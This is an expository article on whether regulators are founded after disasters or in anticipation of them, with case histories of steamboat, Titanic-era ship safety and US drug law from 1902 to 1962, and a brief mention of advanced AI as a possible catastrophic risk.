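# Crisis-driven and anticipatory creation of regulatory institutions

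## What crisis-driven and anticipatory mean, and how to tell them apart

Most countries control dangerous technologies through standing public bodies that license, inspect, fine and sometimes forbid. Governments have often founded such bodies, or given them their main powers, after a disaster. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014) traces this pattern from the mining accidents, railway accidents and cholera epidemics of the nineteenth century to London's "killer fogs" and the chemical disasters at Seveso and Bhopal in the twentieth. The sinking of the Titanic is probably the best-known example. In a few fields, governments acted before anyone had suffered the harm they feared.

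People who work in safety tend to regard waiting for harm before acting as a failing. In a 2023 speech, *Federal Aviation Administration Safety Summit*, the chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, complained that government and industry too often act only after people have died, which Congressman Oberstar had called the "tombstone mentality". The chair pointed to two incidents in Hawaii on the same December day. In one, turbulence injured 25 people, and in the other, an aircraft came within several hundred feet of the Pacific. The chair urged the industry to act on these incidents before something worse happened.

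Learning from fatal accidents works tolerably well when each accident is small relative to the society that has to learn from it. After a plane crash, investigators recover the wreckage, lawmakers amend the rules and airlines keep flying. This method fails for a technology whose worst accident would leave nobody able to change the rules. Some researchers fear that advanced AI is such a technology. According to the newsletter The Option Space, many specialists in AI governance expect that a less severe incident, or "warning shot", could move governments to act.

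The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) named the general problem in *The tragedy of the uncommons*. Societies can overcome an ordinary tragedy of the commons, such as overfishing, because they experience the damage and learn to act together, but rare catastrophes give them no such chance to learn. In a lecture on the same theme, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener argued that this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty about the risk, makes the best case for precaution. He also warned that careless precaution can misplace priorities and create one catastrophic risk while reducing another.

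A crisis-driven body is an institution that a government creates, or gives its main powers, in response to harm that has already happened. An anticipatory body is one that a government creates before the serious harm it is meant to prevent has happened.

Some cases are harder to classify. A body founded after a non-catastrophic shock, meaning an event that alarms a government without killing or injuring many people, still counts as anticipatory because the serious harm is still ahead. If an agency spends years with authority only to study and recommend, then gains the authority to license or forbid after people die, it counts as crisis-driven, because firms can ignore recommendations.

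### How a disaster turns into a law

The usual explanation of why a disaster brings about change that years of argument did not comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy for his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe his three "streams" in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*. The problem stream contains the issues competing for policymakers' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop proposals. The politics stream consists of party strength, interest group preferences and the national mood. The streams run largely independently. Now and then a policy window opens, a short period in which someone can join a recognised problem to a ready proposal while politicians are willing to act. Kingdon called the people who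 invest time and money in joining them policy entrepreneurs.

Most policy windows close before anyone uses them, because attention moves to another problem before officials can work out a solution from scratch (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016). Proposals may therefore have to exist before the attention arrives. If so, we should normally expect to find a bill that predates the crisis, and finding one should not be taken to disprove that the crisis led to the regulator's creation.

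Kingdon's framework explains less about the long periods in which nothing changes. For these periods, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses Baumgartner and Jones's concept of "policy monopolies", stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and which institutions may deal with it. A disaster can help break such a monopoly by bringing in outsiders.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for the push that a problem often needs, but he applied it loosely, to disasters, to symbols that catch on and even to a policymaker's personal experience. *After Disaster*, political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defined the term more strictly. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes or reveals possible harm to a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers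 and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials and firms cannot first define the problem in private.

The strict definition excludes some very large crises. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) conclude that COVID-19 falls outside it because experts had expected a pandemic, the harm had no single location, and it unfolded over many months. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event. The dispute is partly over words, but it matters for any danger that builds gradually, because the public and lawmakers may never become alarmed at the same time.

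The word "potential" is needed because nobody can tell how much an event focused attention until its effects have played out. Birkland (2019) concedes this limit of his theory in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that he marked as work in progress. In his own research, he looked for effects over two years. He argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but do not create new policies by themselves. If only disasters that changed the law counted as focusing events, it would be true by definition that focusing events change the law. Evidence that an event drew attention therefore has to be separate from evidence about what lawmakers then did.

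### Five facts to collect about each body

Five facts make it possible to compare regulators from different countries and centuries: the dates of the first serious harm, the first drafted bill, the law, and the regulator's start of work, and the powers the regulator received. A drafted bill here means a written legislative proposal that predates the event usually credited with getting it passed.

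In an invented country, firms begin to sell hydrogen heaters for homes in 1990. An explosion kills three people in 1994. Engineers at the energy ministry draft a bill for a heater inspectorate in 1997, but the manufacturers get it defeated in committee. In 2001 a block of flats explodes and forty people die. Parliament passes an act the next year.

| Fact | The heater inspectorate | What follows |
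|---|---|---|
| First serious harm | 1994, three deaths | Harm preceded the law, so the body is crisis-driven |
| First drafted bill | 1997 | The proposal is four years older than the famous explosion |
| Law | 2002 | Parliament acted within about a year of the explosion |
| Start of work | 2004 | The lead time, from decision to usable powers, was two years |
| Powers granted | Licenses fitters and orders recalls, but cannot block a new model before sale | The powers are binding but apply mostly after a product is in homes |

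The dates suggest that the 2001 explosion determined when the law creating this inspectorate passed, but that the engineers had already decided most of what was in it. A popular history that began in 2001 would miss their work. The explosion still mattered, because the bill had failed without it, and the smaller accident of 1994 may also have prompted the draft. A historian would have to compare the 1997 text with the 2002 act to establish how much the disaster added. If the engineers had started writing only after the flats exploded, there would be a much stronger case that the disaster shaped the law's contents as well as its timing. If parliament had passed the act in 1993, before either accident, the inspectorate would have been anticipatory.

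According to DeLeo and colleagues, the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Balleisen puts the government's earlier investment in blocked reforms first among the factors that separate "significant" from "cosmetic" change after a crisis. Dates can show that an institution existed before the crisis people associate with it. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that shaped technology policy, notes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, although many people associate American nuclear regulation with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It adds that the accident reinforced rules that were already tightening.

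Checking the start date and the powers guards against a different error, treating the signing of a law as the end of the process. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster is no proof that lawmakers learned anything, because many such laws merely send more money to existing institutions. A short window also doesn't mean quick results. Balleisen finds that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, partly because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write.

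### What would count as success

An anticipatory body counts as successful here if it meets four conditions. It must have existed before the serious harm. It must have had binding powers, meaning legal authority to license, inspect, order, fine or forbid. It must have used those powers against someone's wishes. And it must have survived, with its powers intact, through changes of government and pressure from the industry. Britain's regulator of embryo research may meet all four.

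These conditions do not require the body to have prevented a disaster, even though that is its purpose, because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. A record without disasters is equally consistent with good regulation, a technology that was never very dangerous, and luck.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about whether a regulator works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a technology has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year without a regulator, and that an effective regulator would halve that to 0.5 per cent. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe is about 82 per cent (0.99 to the twentieth power) if the regulator achieves nothing, and about 90 per cent (0.995 to the twentieth power) if it works as intended. Twenty quiet years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the effective regulator as under the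 useless one.

The same rarity hampers the people who run dangerous systems. *Social Control of Technological Risks* says that most individuals, and even most institutions, that work with such systems will never experience a severe failure, so they learn slowly from operations. Smaller failures are the best substitute. Civil aviation tracks its nonfatal failures meticulously, and the NTSB chair said the reason for studying incidents was to prevent the next accident. For an anticipatory body, the comparable evidence would be near misses, licences refused and defects found by inspectors. This evidence is indirect, and an agency that counts its own refusals has a stake in how high the total is.

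### The disasters that produced nothing

Historians of regulation usually start from an existing agency and work back to its origin, so they miss the disasters that produced no agency. Suppose there were a hundred disasters and ten regulators, nine of which each followed a different disaster. A historian who started from the regulators would find that 90 per cent of them followed a disaster, while one who started from the disasters would find that only 9 per cent led to a regulator. Both figures would be right, but only the second helps someone judge whether the next disaster will lead to a regulator.

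Existing lists have this slant. Of the twelve entries in the AI Impacts list, ten record some change in policy, institutions or public opinion. The exceptions are extreme weather, where the effect on climate policy is unclear, and the hypothesis that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which led to no significant policy change. The list is useful for examples, but it can't be used to estimate a success rate, because its compilers were looking for events that activists had used to press for policy.

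Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) started from the events and got a very different result. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, they examined natural hazards in 85 countries over eight years. They measured the events' frequency and their severity in deaths, economic losses and people affected, and controlled for income, each country's initial policies and the type of hazard. Neither frequency nor severity was generally associated with better policy for reducing disaster risk. Nohrstedt says in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that countries' readiness to change did not depend on their level of development either.

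This study is the best available evidence against the tombstone story, but it applies imperfectly to technology because an earthquake, unlike a product, has no manufacturer to license. It also measured disaster-risk policy rather than the founding of agencies, and an average across 85 countries could hide the exceptional disaster that transforms a field. Still, the findings make it unsafe to assume that enough deaths will produce a regulator. School shootings in the United States, which DeLeo and colleagues cite, repeatedly draw attention but seldom change policy, because rival groups promote many competing accounts of the problem.

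### Too early to know, too late to control

Governments that want to act before the first disaster face a difficulty that the British historian of science David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the harms are plain, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology, and change is slow and costly. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or urban smog. By the time everyone could see the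 smog, cities depended on cars.

An anticipatory body works under the first difficulty and a crisis-driven body under the second. A disaster temporarily eases the second difficulty, because it weakens the industry's defenders just as the harm becomes undeniable. Founders of an anticipatory body have no such help. According to Wiener's lecture, experts also tend to worry about rare catastrophes more than the public.

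Collingridge's advice was to give up on prediction and prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo at little expense. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to spend on it without some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be. The advice is also no help with a catastrophe that cannot be undone. Croy's better point is that foresight comes in degrees, since few technologies are so new that nothing about them is predictable.

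Experience since 1980 mostly supports him. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that industrial democracies have managed many hazards well despite the dilemma, especially when new technologies cause damage in familiar ways, such as through known pollutants. They have also done well with nuclear power and civil aviation, where rare failures are poorly understood but a few competent operators can build in several layers of protection. The article predicts the most trouble from newly identified causes of harm, from risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and from "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". A government that sets up a regulator early in one of these areas has to define the regulator's powers before anyone can say precisely what it should look for.

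## Ship safety from steamboat boilers to the Titanic

Exploding steamboat boilers led to the first federal safety regulation in the United States. The first major explosion, aboard the Washington, came in 1816. In 1824 the Aetna blew up in New York harbour, killing 13 people, and a House committee produced a bill that never passed. Another bill failed in 1832. It would have required a licence for every steamboat and a pressure test of its boilers every three months (Mashaw, 2008, *Administration and "The Democracy"*).

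The Senate passed its own bill in early 1838, but it became law only after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati that April and prompted the House to act. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, put the dead at 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* gives more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which would mean a higher toll.

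### The law that failed and the law that worked

Under the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* (1838), a steamboat's owner asked a federal judge to appoint an inspector, then paid the inspector five dollars to examine the hull and five more for the boilers. The inspector had to say whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the Act gave no test for deciding this. No agency supervised the inspectors, who competed for fees, and captains whose routes crossed several districts could pick the most lenient one. Ten years later the Commissioner of Patents, whose findings Mashaw summarises, told the Senate that the system had become little more than a tax on steamboats.

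The penalties worked no better. A crew member whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour for manslaughter, and juries were reluctant to convict people of such a serious crime for a careless mistake. Prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first decade and won nine, and the government reduced or cancelled the penalty in six of those. Some of the Act's technical rules were also mistaken. It told crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which may have set off explosions in certain conditions. It also required iron rods or chains instead of rope steering lines, which made boats so hard to steer that Congress withdrew the rule in 1843.

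Congress already had better advice from the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia that the Treasury had paid in the early 1830s to find out why boilers exploded. The physicist Alexander Dallas Bache led the work, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. Some engineers believed that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then ignited. Others believed that pumping water into an overheated boiler caused a surge of pressure. The experiments disproved both theories and showed that a boiler could burst violently without any sudden rise in pressure. In 1836 Bache offered Congress a twenty-section draft bill that specified the metals and minimum plate thickness for boilers and required inspectors to test each boiler with water at three times its working pressure. Mashaw finds that Congress left nearly all of the study's technical proposals out of the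 1838 Act, and the Act's wording supports him, although Langlois and colleagues say that the study influenced the Act.

Accidents continued for fourteen years before Congress replaced the system. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts seven boiler explosions and more than 700 deaths in the eight months before the new law. That death toll looks too high for boilers alone, since data in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. The entry may include fires, collisions or accidents elsewhere.

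The 1852 Act put nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the president, in charge of local hull and boiler inspectors. The local inspectors drew salaries, and their fees went to the Treasury. They could arrive without notice, take evidence under oath, and refuse or revoke the licences that passenger steamers, pilots and engineers now needed. The supervising inspectors, sitting as a board, could write binding rules of navigation, and they had a first set ready when the Act took effect on 1 January 1853, four months after it passed. By March, inspectors in Cincinnati had suspended pilots who had failed to sound their bells and whistles regularly in fog before a collision. Ferries, tugs and freight boats stayed under the 1838 Act, and within a year the board was asking Congress to bring them under the new one.

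Most of the Institute's technical rules finally became law in 1852, although Congress halved the test pressure for no scientific reason that Mashaw could find. He credits most of the improvement to the inspectors' powers, which had also been proposed years earlier. A Senate committee called in 1840 for compulsory inspection by "competent and sworn officers", and steam engineers in Cincinnati asked in 1844 for engineers to need licences.

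Deaths fell from 1,571 in the five years before the Act to 315 in the five years after it, according to official figures published in 1857. The earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors counted. Halving the earlier number to correct for this still leaves a drop of more than half.

Langlois and colleagues have better data, because they compare deaths from explosions with the distance people travelled. Their yearly rates average about 10.5 deaths per 100 million person-miles for 1848 to 1852, about 1.9 for the next five years, and about 4.2 for 1858 to 1860. They find no effect from the 1838 Act and a clear one from the 1852 Act. They also find that steamboats had been getting safer since the 1820s as pumps, gauges and boilers improved, so the 1852 Act brought forward an improvement that was already under way. They estimate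 that if the earlier trend had continued, there would have been more than four times as many explosions in 1853 as there were, but only 1.7 times as many in 1860.

They also suggest that government research may have saved more lives than the inspectors did, since the Patent Office reissued the Institute's findings in 10,000 copies in 1849. However, their own tests give more support to the inspectors' effect, with a significant break in 1852 and none in 1848 or 1850, although the effect of knowledge that spread slowly would be hard to tell apart from the general trend.

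### The Sultana

The inspection service was twelve years old when the Sultana's boilers exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis on 27 April 1865. The army had put more than 2,000 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps, on a boat certified to carry 376. A few days earlier, at Vicksburg, a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler instead of making the full repair it needed. Estimates of the death toll range from about 1,100 to 1,800, so the explosion may have killed more people than the sinking of the Titanic.

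Congress did not overhaul steamboat law until 1871, by which time other accidents had prompted it to act. The Sultana explosion met Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, but it did not lead to an overhaul, partly because it happened as the Civil War was ending. The day before, John Wilkes Booth, President Lincoln's assassin, had died and a large Confederate army had surrendered. Newspapers had little space for a steamboat accident, and their readers had seen longer casualty lists during four years of war.

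It also revealed no obvious gap for a new law to fill, since inspectors were already testing boilers and limiting passenger numbers, and the army had ignored the limit. The natural remedy was to punish the officers responsible. A court martial convicted one of them, but the army threw out the verdict.

### The Titanic and the table that stopped at 10,000 tons

British rules later had the same weakness as the American law. The 1852 Act based the number of lifeboats on a ship's tonnage instead of the number of people aboard, and it required six for every passenger steamer above 1,500 tons, however large. In 1894 Britain's Board of Trade, the department responsible for merchant shipping, issued a similar table that ended at "10,000 and upwards". The largest emigrant steamer then afloat measured 12,952 tons, but the Titanic, which hit an iceberg and sank in April 1912 with the loss of about 1,500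 lives, measured 46,328 tons.

The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Board of Trade's Administration* (1912), calculated that the rules required the Titanic to have boats or rafts for 962 people. The ship carried boats for 1,178, but it had 2,201 people aboard and could lawfully have carried 3,547.

In 1887, a House of Commons committee had already recommended that the law require all seagoing passenger ships to carry enough boats and other equipment to save everybody aboard in moderate weather. The committee doubted, however, that a crew could man and launch so many boats if a ship sank quickly. Parliament passed an act the next year, but the table of boat requirements that eventually followed left out the principle of providing for everyone aboard.

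Sir Alfred Chalmers, the Board's nautical adviser from 1896 to 1911, told the inquiry why he had not changed the table. He said that liners were the safest way to travel and that a government department should not impose rules on a trade with a clean record. He added that ships were getting stronger, that wireless had spread, that agreed routes reduced the danger from ice, and that extra boats would need extra crew who would have no other work. Owners were also carrying more boats than the law required. The inquiry saw "much force" in this but held that it did not excuse the delay. His argument from the record was the weakest, because a run of safe years is little evidence about the risk of such a rare accident.

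The Board had started to revise the table before the sinking. In February 1911 its president told the Commons that he would refer the question to an advisory committee (Hansard, 1911). Two weeks later the Board's principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have required enough boats for everyone aboard the Titanic on the night it sank, although a concession for ships with watertight compartments could have reduced the requirement to 1,750 places.

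The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, in *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, calculated that under the advisory committee's plan of July 1911, a ship of the Titanic's size with wireless and approved bulkheads could have sailed with boats for only 830 people, fewer than the Titanic's boats could hold. The Board of Trade did not adopt the plan, and in late March 1912 its professional adviser drafted another scale that would have required space for about 1,380. The Board's reply to the committee is dated 16 April 1912, the day after the sinking, although the inquiry was satisfied that officials had ordered the letter beforehand.

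In the Commons that May, a critic of the Board's "hopelessly antiquated" rules pointed out that the committee had reported ten months before the disaster (Hansard, 1912). Adopting its recommendations promptly would probably have saved nobody, since the ship already carried more than the committee's minimum. The disaster therefore did more than speed up a reform in progress, because without it Britain would probably have just added a few rows to the old table.

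A United States Senate subcommittee under William Alden Smith began hearing witnesses in New York four days after the Titanic sank and reported in May. The British inquiry, under Lord Mersey, reported in July. Both recommended lifeboats for everyone aboard. By September the Board had issued rules requiring this on foreign-going ships, according to *Life-Saving at Sea*, a newspaper dispatch from London. The new rules also based the number of davits, the cranes that lower the boats, on a ship's length instead of its tonnage.

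In January 1914 thirteen countries signed the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which was due to take effect in July 1915. The First World War broke out before then, and the treaty never came into force, although some governments applied parts of it domestically. Its replacement was signed in 1929 and took effect in 1933, twenty-one years after the Titanic sank.

| Measure | Before the sinking | Afterwards |
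|---|---|---|
| Lifeboats for everyone | A Commons committee recommended them in 1887 | Britain required them on foreign-going ships in 1912 |
| Wireless | American law required it on many passenger ships from 1911, and Britain's advisory committee proposed it for large ones that July | Congress required operators to keep watch day and night |
| Ice | Companies agreed on safer routes and ships passed on warnings | American ships patrolled from 1912, and other countries agreed to share the cost |
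| Common minimum standards | Each country set its own | SOLAS set them in 1914, but a version took effect only in 1933 |

The ice patrol was the most original of these measures and the only one that created a permanent new service. The US Navy sent cruisers in 1912, and the Revenue Cutter Service, a forerunner of the Coast Guard, took over the next year. The patrol could begin without waiting for the treaty because one government already owned the ships. It is a crisis-driven body without binding powers, so it can tell captains where the ice is but cannot order them to slow down.

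### The Eastland and its extra lifeboats

Lifeboats alone were not enough even on the Titanic, where about 700 people survived although the boats had room for 1,178. In an August 1912 report, summarised in the newspaper article *Titanic Lessons*, the Board's advisory committee noted how difficult it had been to make full use of the boats even in calm weather. The committee put the stability and seaworthiness of the ship first.

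On 24 July 1915 the excursion steamer Eastland rolled over at its mooring in the Chicago River with about 2,500 people aboard for a company picnic, and 844 of them died. Three weeks earlier its owners had added three lifeboats and six rafts high on the ship. Congress had passed the Seamen's Act that March, requiring more lifeboats on passenger ships. In his 1995 book *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic*, the economic historian George Hilton argued that the weight of the added boats and rafts had finally capsized the ship. Before the Act passed, a Great Lakes shipping manager had warned Congress that some shallow lake steamers would turn over if they had to carry so many boats.

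However, the ship had been dangerous for years. It had listed badly with passengers aboard in 1904, long before the owners added the boats. Its crew kept it upright by adjusting the water in its ballast tanks, and on the morning of the disaster they failed to correct the list in time. The law had not yet forced the owners to add the boats, because the Seamen's Act did not bind American ships until November, and the extra equipment also helped them get a higher passenger limit. The boats were probably one cause among several, though on a ship so close to capsizing, a few tons on the upper decks could have been decisive.

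Lawmakers had applied a lifeboat rule meant for ocean liners to lake steamers. The Titanic took more than two and a half hours to sink, far from help, whereas the Eastland rolled over beside a wharf within minutes, too quickly for anyone to launch a boat. Shipowners had warned that extra lifeboats could make the steamers unstable, but they also stood to pay for the boats, which made the warning easy to dismiss. Lawmakers could have checked whether the owners were right by requiring a stability test whenever boats were added.

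## American drug law from 1902 to 1962

Congress passed four major laws on medicines between 1902 and 1962, each after deaths or a scandal. The first required vaccine makers to be licensed. The other three built up the agency that became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can keep a new drug off the American market. The drafting of the 1938 law is especially well documented, which makes it a good test of whether a disaster only leads Congress to pass a bill that someone has already written.

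### Contaminated antitoxin and a novel about meat

In the autumn of 1901, thirteen children in St Louis died after receiving diphtheria antitoxin, a serum made from the blood of horses. The city's health board had made the serum, and one of the horses, Jim, had caught tetanus. According to the FDA's history, investigators concluded that two officials had let some of Jim's serum be distributed instead of destroying all of it. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

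President Theodore Roosevelt signed the Biologics Control Act on 1 July 1902 without any publicity. The Medical Society of the District of Columbia had proposed the law with help from the federal Hygienic Laboratory. It required any establishment that made or sold vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines to hold an annual licence (United States Pharmacopeia, *1902 Biologics Control Act*).

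The doctors seem to have written their bill after the deaths, so the disaster probably prompted the proposal as well as the votes for it. Within a year of the first death, the government had binding powers to regulate manufacturers before their products reached patients. But the law covered trade between states, so it would probably not have applied to a city that made serum only for its own residents, as St Louis had.

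Members of Congress had been introducing food and drug bills for decades before the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 passed, and Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, had campaigned for a law. Upton Sinclair then published *The Jungle*, a novel about Chicago's filthy meat plants, which "eased the path" for the Act, according to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007). The novel can explain why the law passed in 1906, but because it was about meat, it can hardly explain the law's drug provisions.

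Public outrage alone may not explain even the timing. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, distinguish three broad views of why federal regulation grew in these years, only one of which is that it served the public interest. Established manufacturers also stood to gain from national rules that made it harder for cheaper rivals to compete.

The 1906 Act banned adulterated and misbranded drugs, but it did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. A company could legally sell a lethal drug if it matched its stated strength and had an accurate label. According to *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (Junod, 2018), Wiley expected his chemists to find violations and explain them to the makers, who would then correct them.

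The ban on false labels was also weak. The Supreme Court held that it did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended the law in 1912 but outlawed only claims that were "false and fraudulent", so a jury had to believe that the seller meant to deceive. The maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that some diabetics took instead of insulin, won an acquittal under this wording.

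### Five years of bills

The best account of what happened next comes from David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft the bill to replace the 1906 Act. In the spring of 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, obtained President Franklin Roosevelt's permission to revise the Act. FDA officials, government lawyers and three outside advisers began drafting in late March. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor and former New York City health commissioner, introduced their bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not finished reading it.

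The drafters had instructions to keep the existing arrangement, in which the FDA looked for violations after a product was on sale and the Justice Department prosecuted them. Cavers, in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, writes that a licensing system would have protected consumers much better if it had been feasible. He thought Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of running it. The list in FDA's *Part II* of changes the agency wanted in these years includes food standards, factory inspections and control of advertising, but not review of drugs before sale.

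Even without licensing, the bill met fierce resistance. Makers of patent medicines said it would end Americans' right to treat themselves, and publishers feared for their advertising revenue. The *New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Federal law barred the FDA from spending money on lobbying, so officials assembled an exhibition of harmful and fraudulent products that they had no legal power to stop. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors".

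Three disputes took up most of the time. Manufacturers wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a mislabelled product in many places at once, and in 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict the practice. Apple growers, whose fruit carried residues of lead and arsenic sprays, wanted the courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on poisons. The bill failed in 1936 because of the third dispute, over whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) should police advertising. The Senate had passed a version in May 1935, and the House passed its own in June 1936 but then rejected a compromise on advertising by 190 votes to 70.

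Copeland introduced another bill in January 1937. The Senate passed it in March, but the House had still not acted on it when people began to die that autumn.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new and valuable drug against bacterial infections. The S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, to sell it as a liquid. A company pharmacist checked the liquid's appearance, flavour and fragrance. Nobody tested it on animals or looked up the solvent in the scientific literature, though either step would have revealed the danger. Cavers put the deaths at at least 73 and perhaps more than 90, while the medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) counts 105.

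The FDA sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could legally seize the product only because an "elixir" must contain alcohol and this one did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no power to seize it.

Copeland's earlier bills would have fixed that defect, because they banned drugs that were dangerous when used as labeled. Cavers nonetheless concedes that the disaster could quite possibly have happened under any of them. Massengill did not know that its product was poisonous, so a ban would not have stopped the first sale. The concession is credible because Cavers, who admits he is biased, had helped write the first of these bills and had reason to say that it would have saved lives.

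Copeland responded with a separate bill that forbade the sale of a new drug across state lines unless the Secretary of Agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use". Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House, and the House committee added it to the main bill with minor changes.

| Subject | 1906 Act, as amended | Copeland's main bills before the deaths | 1938 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
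| Drugs dangerous in normal use | Legal if they met their own standard and had an accurate label | Banned | Banned |
| New drugs before sale | No review | No review | The maker must submit safety tests, and the government can refuse |
| Cosmetics | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| False advertising | Left to the FTC | Moved to the FDA | Left to the FTC |

Under the new section, a manufacturer had to submit its safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of how the drug was made, and the proposed label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe. If they did nothing for 60 days, or 180 if they asked for more time, the manufacturer could start selling. This was weaker than Copeland's first version, which required a favourable finding before any sale. The new section took effect as soon as Roosevelt signed the Act on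 25 June 1938, while most other provisions took effect a year later.

Premarket review of ordinary drugs was therefore an addition, and Cavers says that the tragedy was "directly responsible" for it. The idea was older. Vaccine makers had needed licences since 1902, and the drafters of 1933 had considered licensing but set it aside. Supporters of premarket review had thought it hopeless, but because of the deaths, the Senate passed it without debate as a section of Copeland's separate bill.

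Officials did much to bring this about. Both houses of Congress asked the Secretary of Agriculture for a report on the deaths. The report presented them as avoidable and called for a change in the law, according to *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from MDDUS, a British organisation that defends doctors in legal cases. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter's book documents how FDA officials exploited such opportunities to expand their influence, according to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of the book in Reason.

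According to Carpenter and Sin, scholars commonly hold that regulatory laws follow crises. In this "tragedy narrative", a dramatic event rouses the public, and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. Carpenter and Sin present it as a rival to capture theory, which holds that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit. The tragedy narrative fits the new-drug section of the 1938 Act, which no industry had requested, better than it fits the rest of the Act. Six months after the deaths, manufacturers and growers were still winning the older disputes. In March 1938 Congress settled the advertising dispute in favour of the FTC. That spring, apple growers won a provision in the House bill that made it so easy to challenge regulations that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act. A conference committee softened the provision in June.

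It is less clear whether the deaths also determined when the Act passed. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, says that Congress had resolved most of the arguments by 1937 and that the deaths hastened the final vote. Junod doubts that the law would have passed without the public support they generated. But Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that its supporters mainly feared a weak one. His account also suggests another reason for the timing. A dispute over advertising had killed the bill in 1936, and it was over by the spring of 1938 because the FDA's supporters had lost. Kingdon's description of a finished proposal waiting for an opportunity fits most of the 1938 Act, but not its most important section.

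That section gave the FDA authority over entry to the market, a power few agencies have. Most regulators can fine a company or remove its product after it goes on sale. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, argues that this authority lets the FDA, with fewer resources than most agencies, influence medical research, advertising and drug companies around the world. A company that needs permission has to produce the evidence itself, and it loses money until the agency is convinced.

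### Thalidomide and proof that drugs work

The 1962 amendments grew out of hearings on drug prices that Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee opened in 1959. Witnesses described companies that made a small change to an existing drug, patented the result and promoted it to doctors with exaggerated claims. Doctors did not pay for the drugs they prescribed and were too easily convinced. A former medical director of a drug company testified that the industry's trouble was not its many failures but that "they market so many of their failures". Kefauver concluded that the government should check whether new drugs worked, and he introduced a bill in 1961.

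The 1962 drug amendments would probably have failed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mainly in Europe and Australia. After the story reached the American public that summer, Congress quickly passed the amendments without a dissenting vote.

The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 Act. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who reviewed the application, had repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better evidence that the drug was safe. The law's weakness was that companies could send unapproved drugs to doctors for experimental use with very little supervision, and some American doctors had received thalidomide this way.

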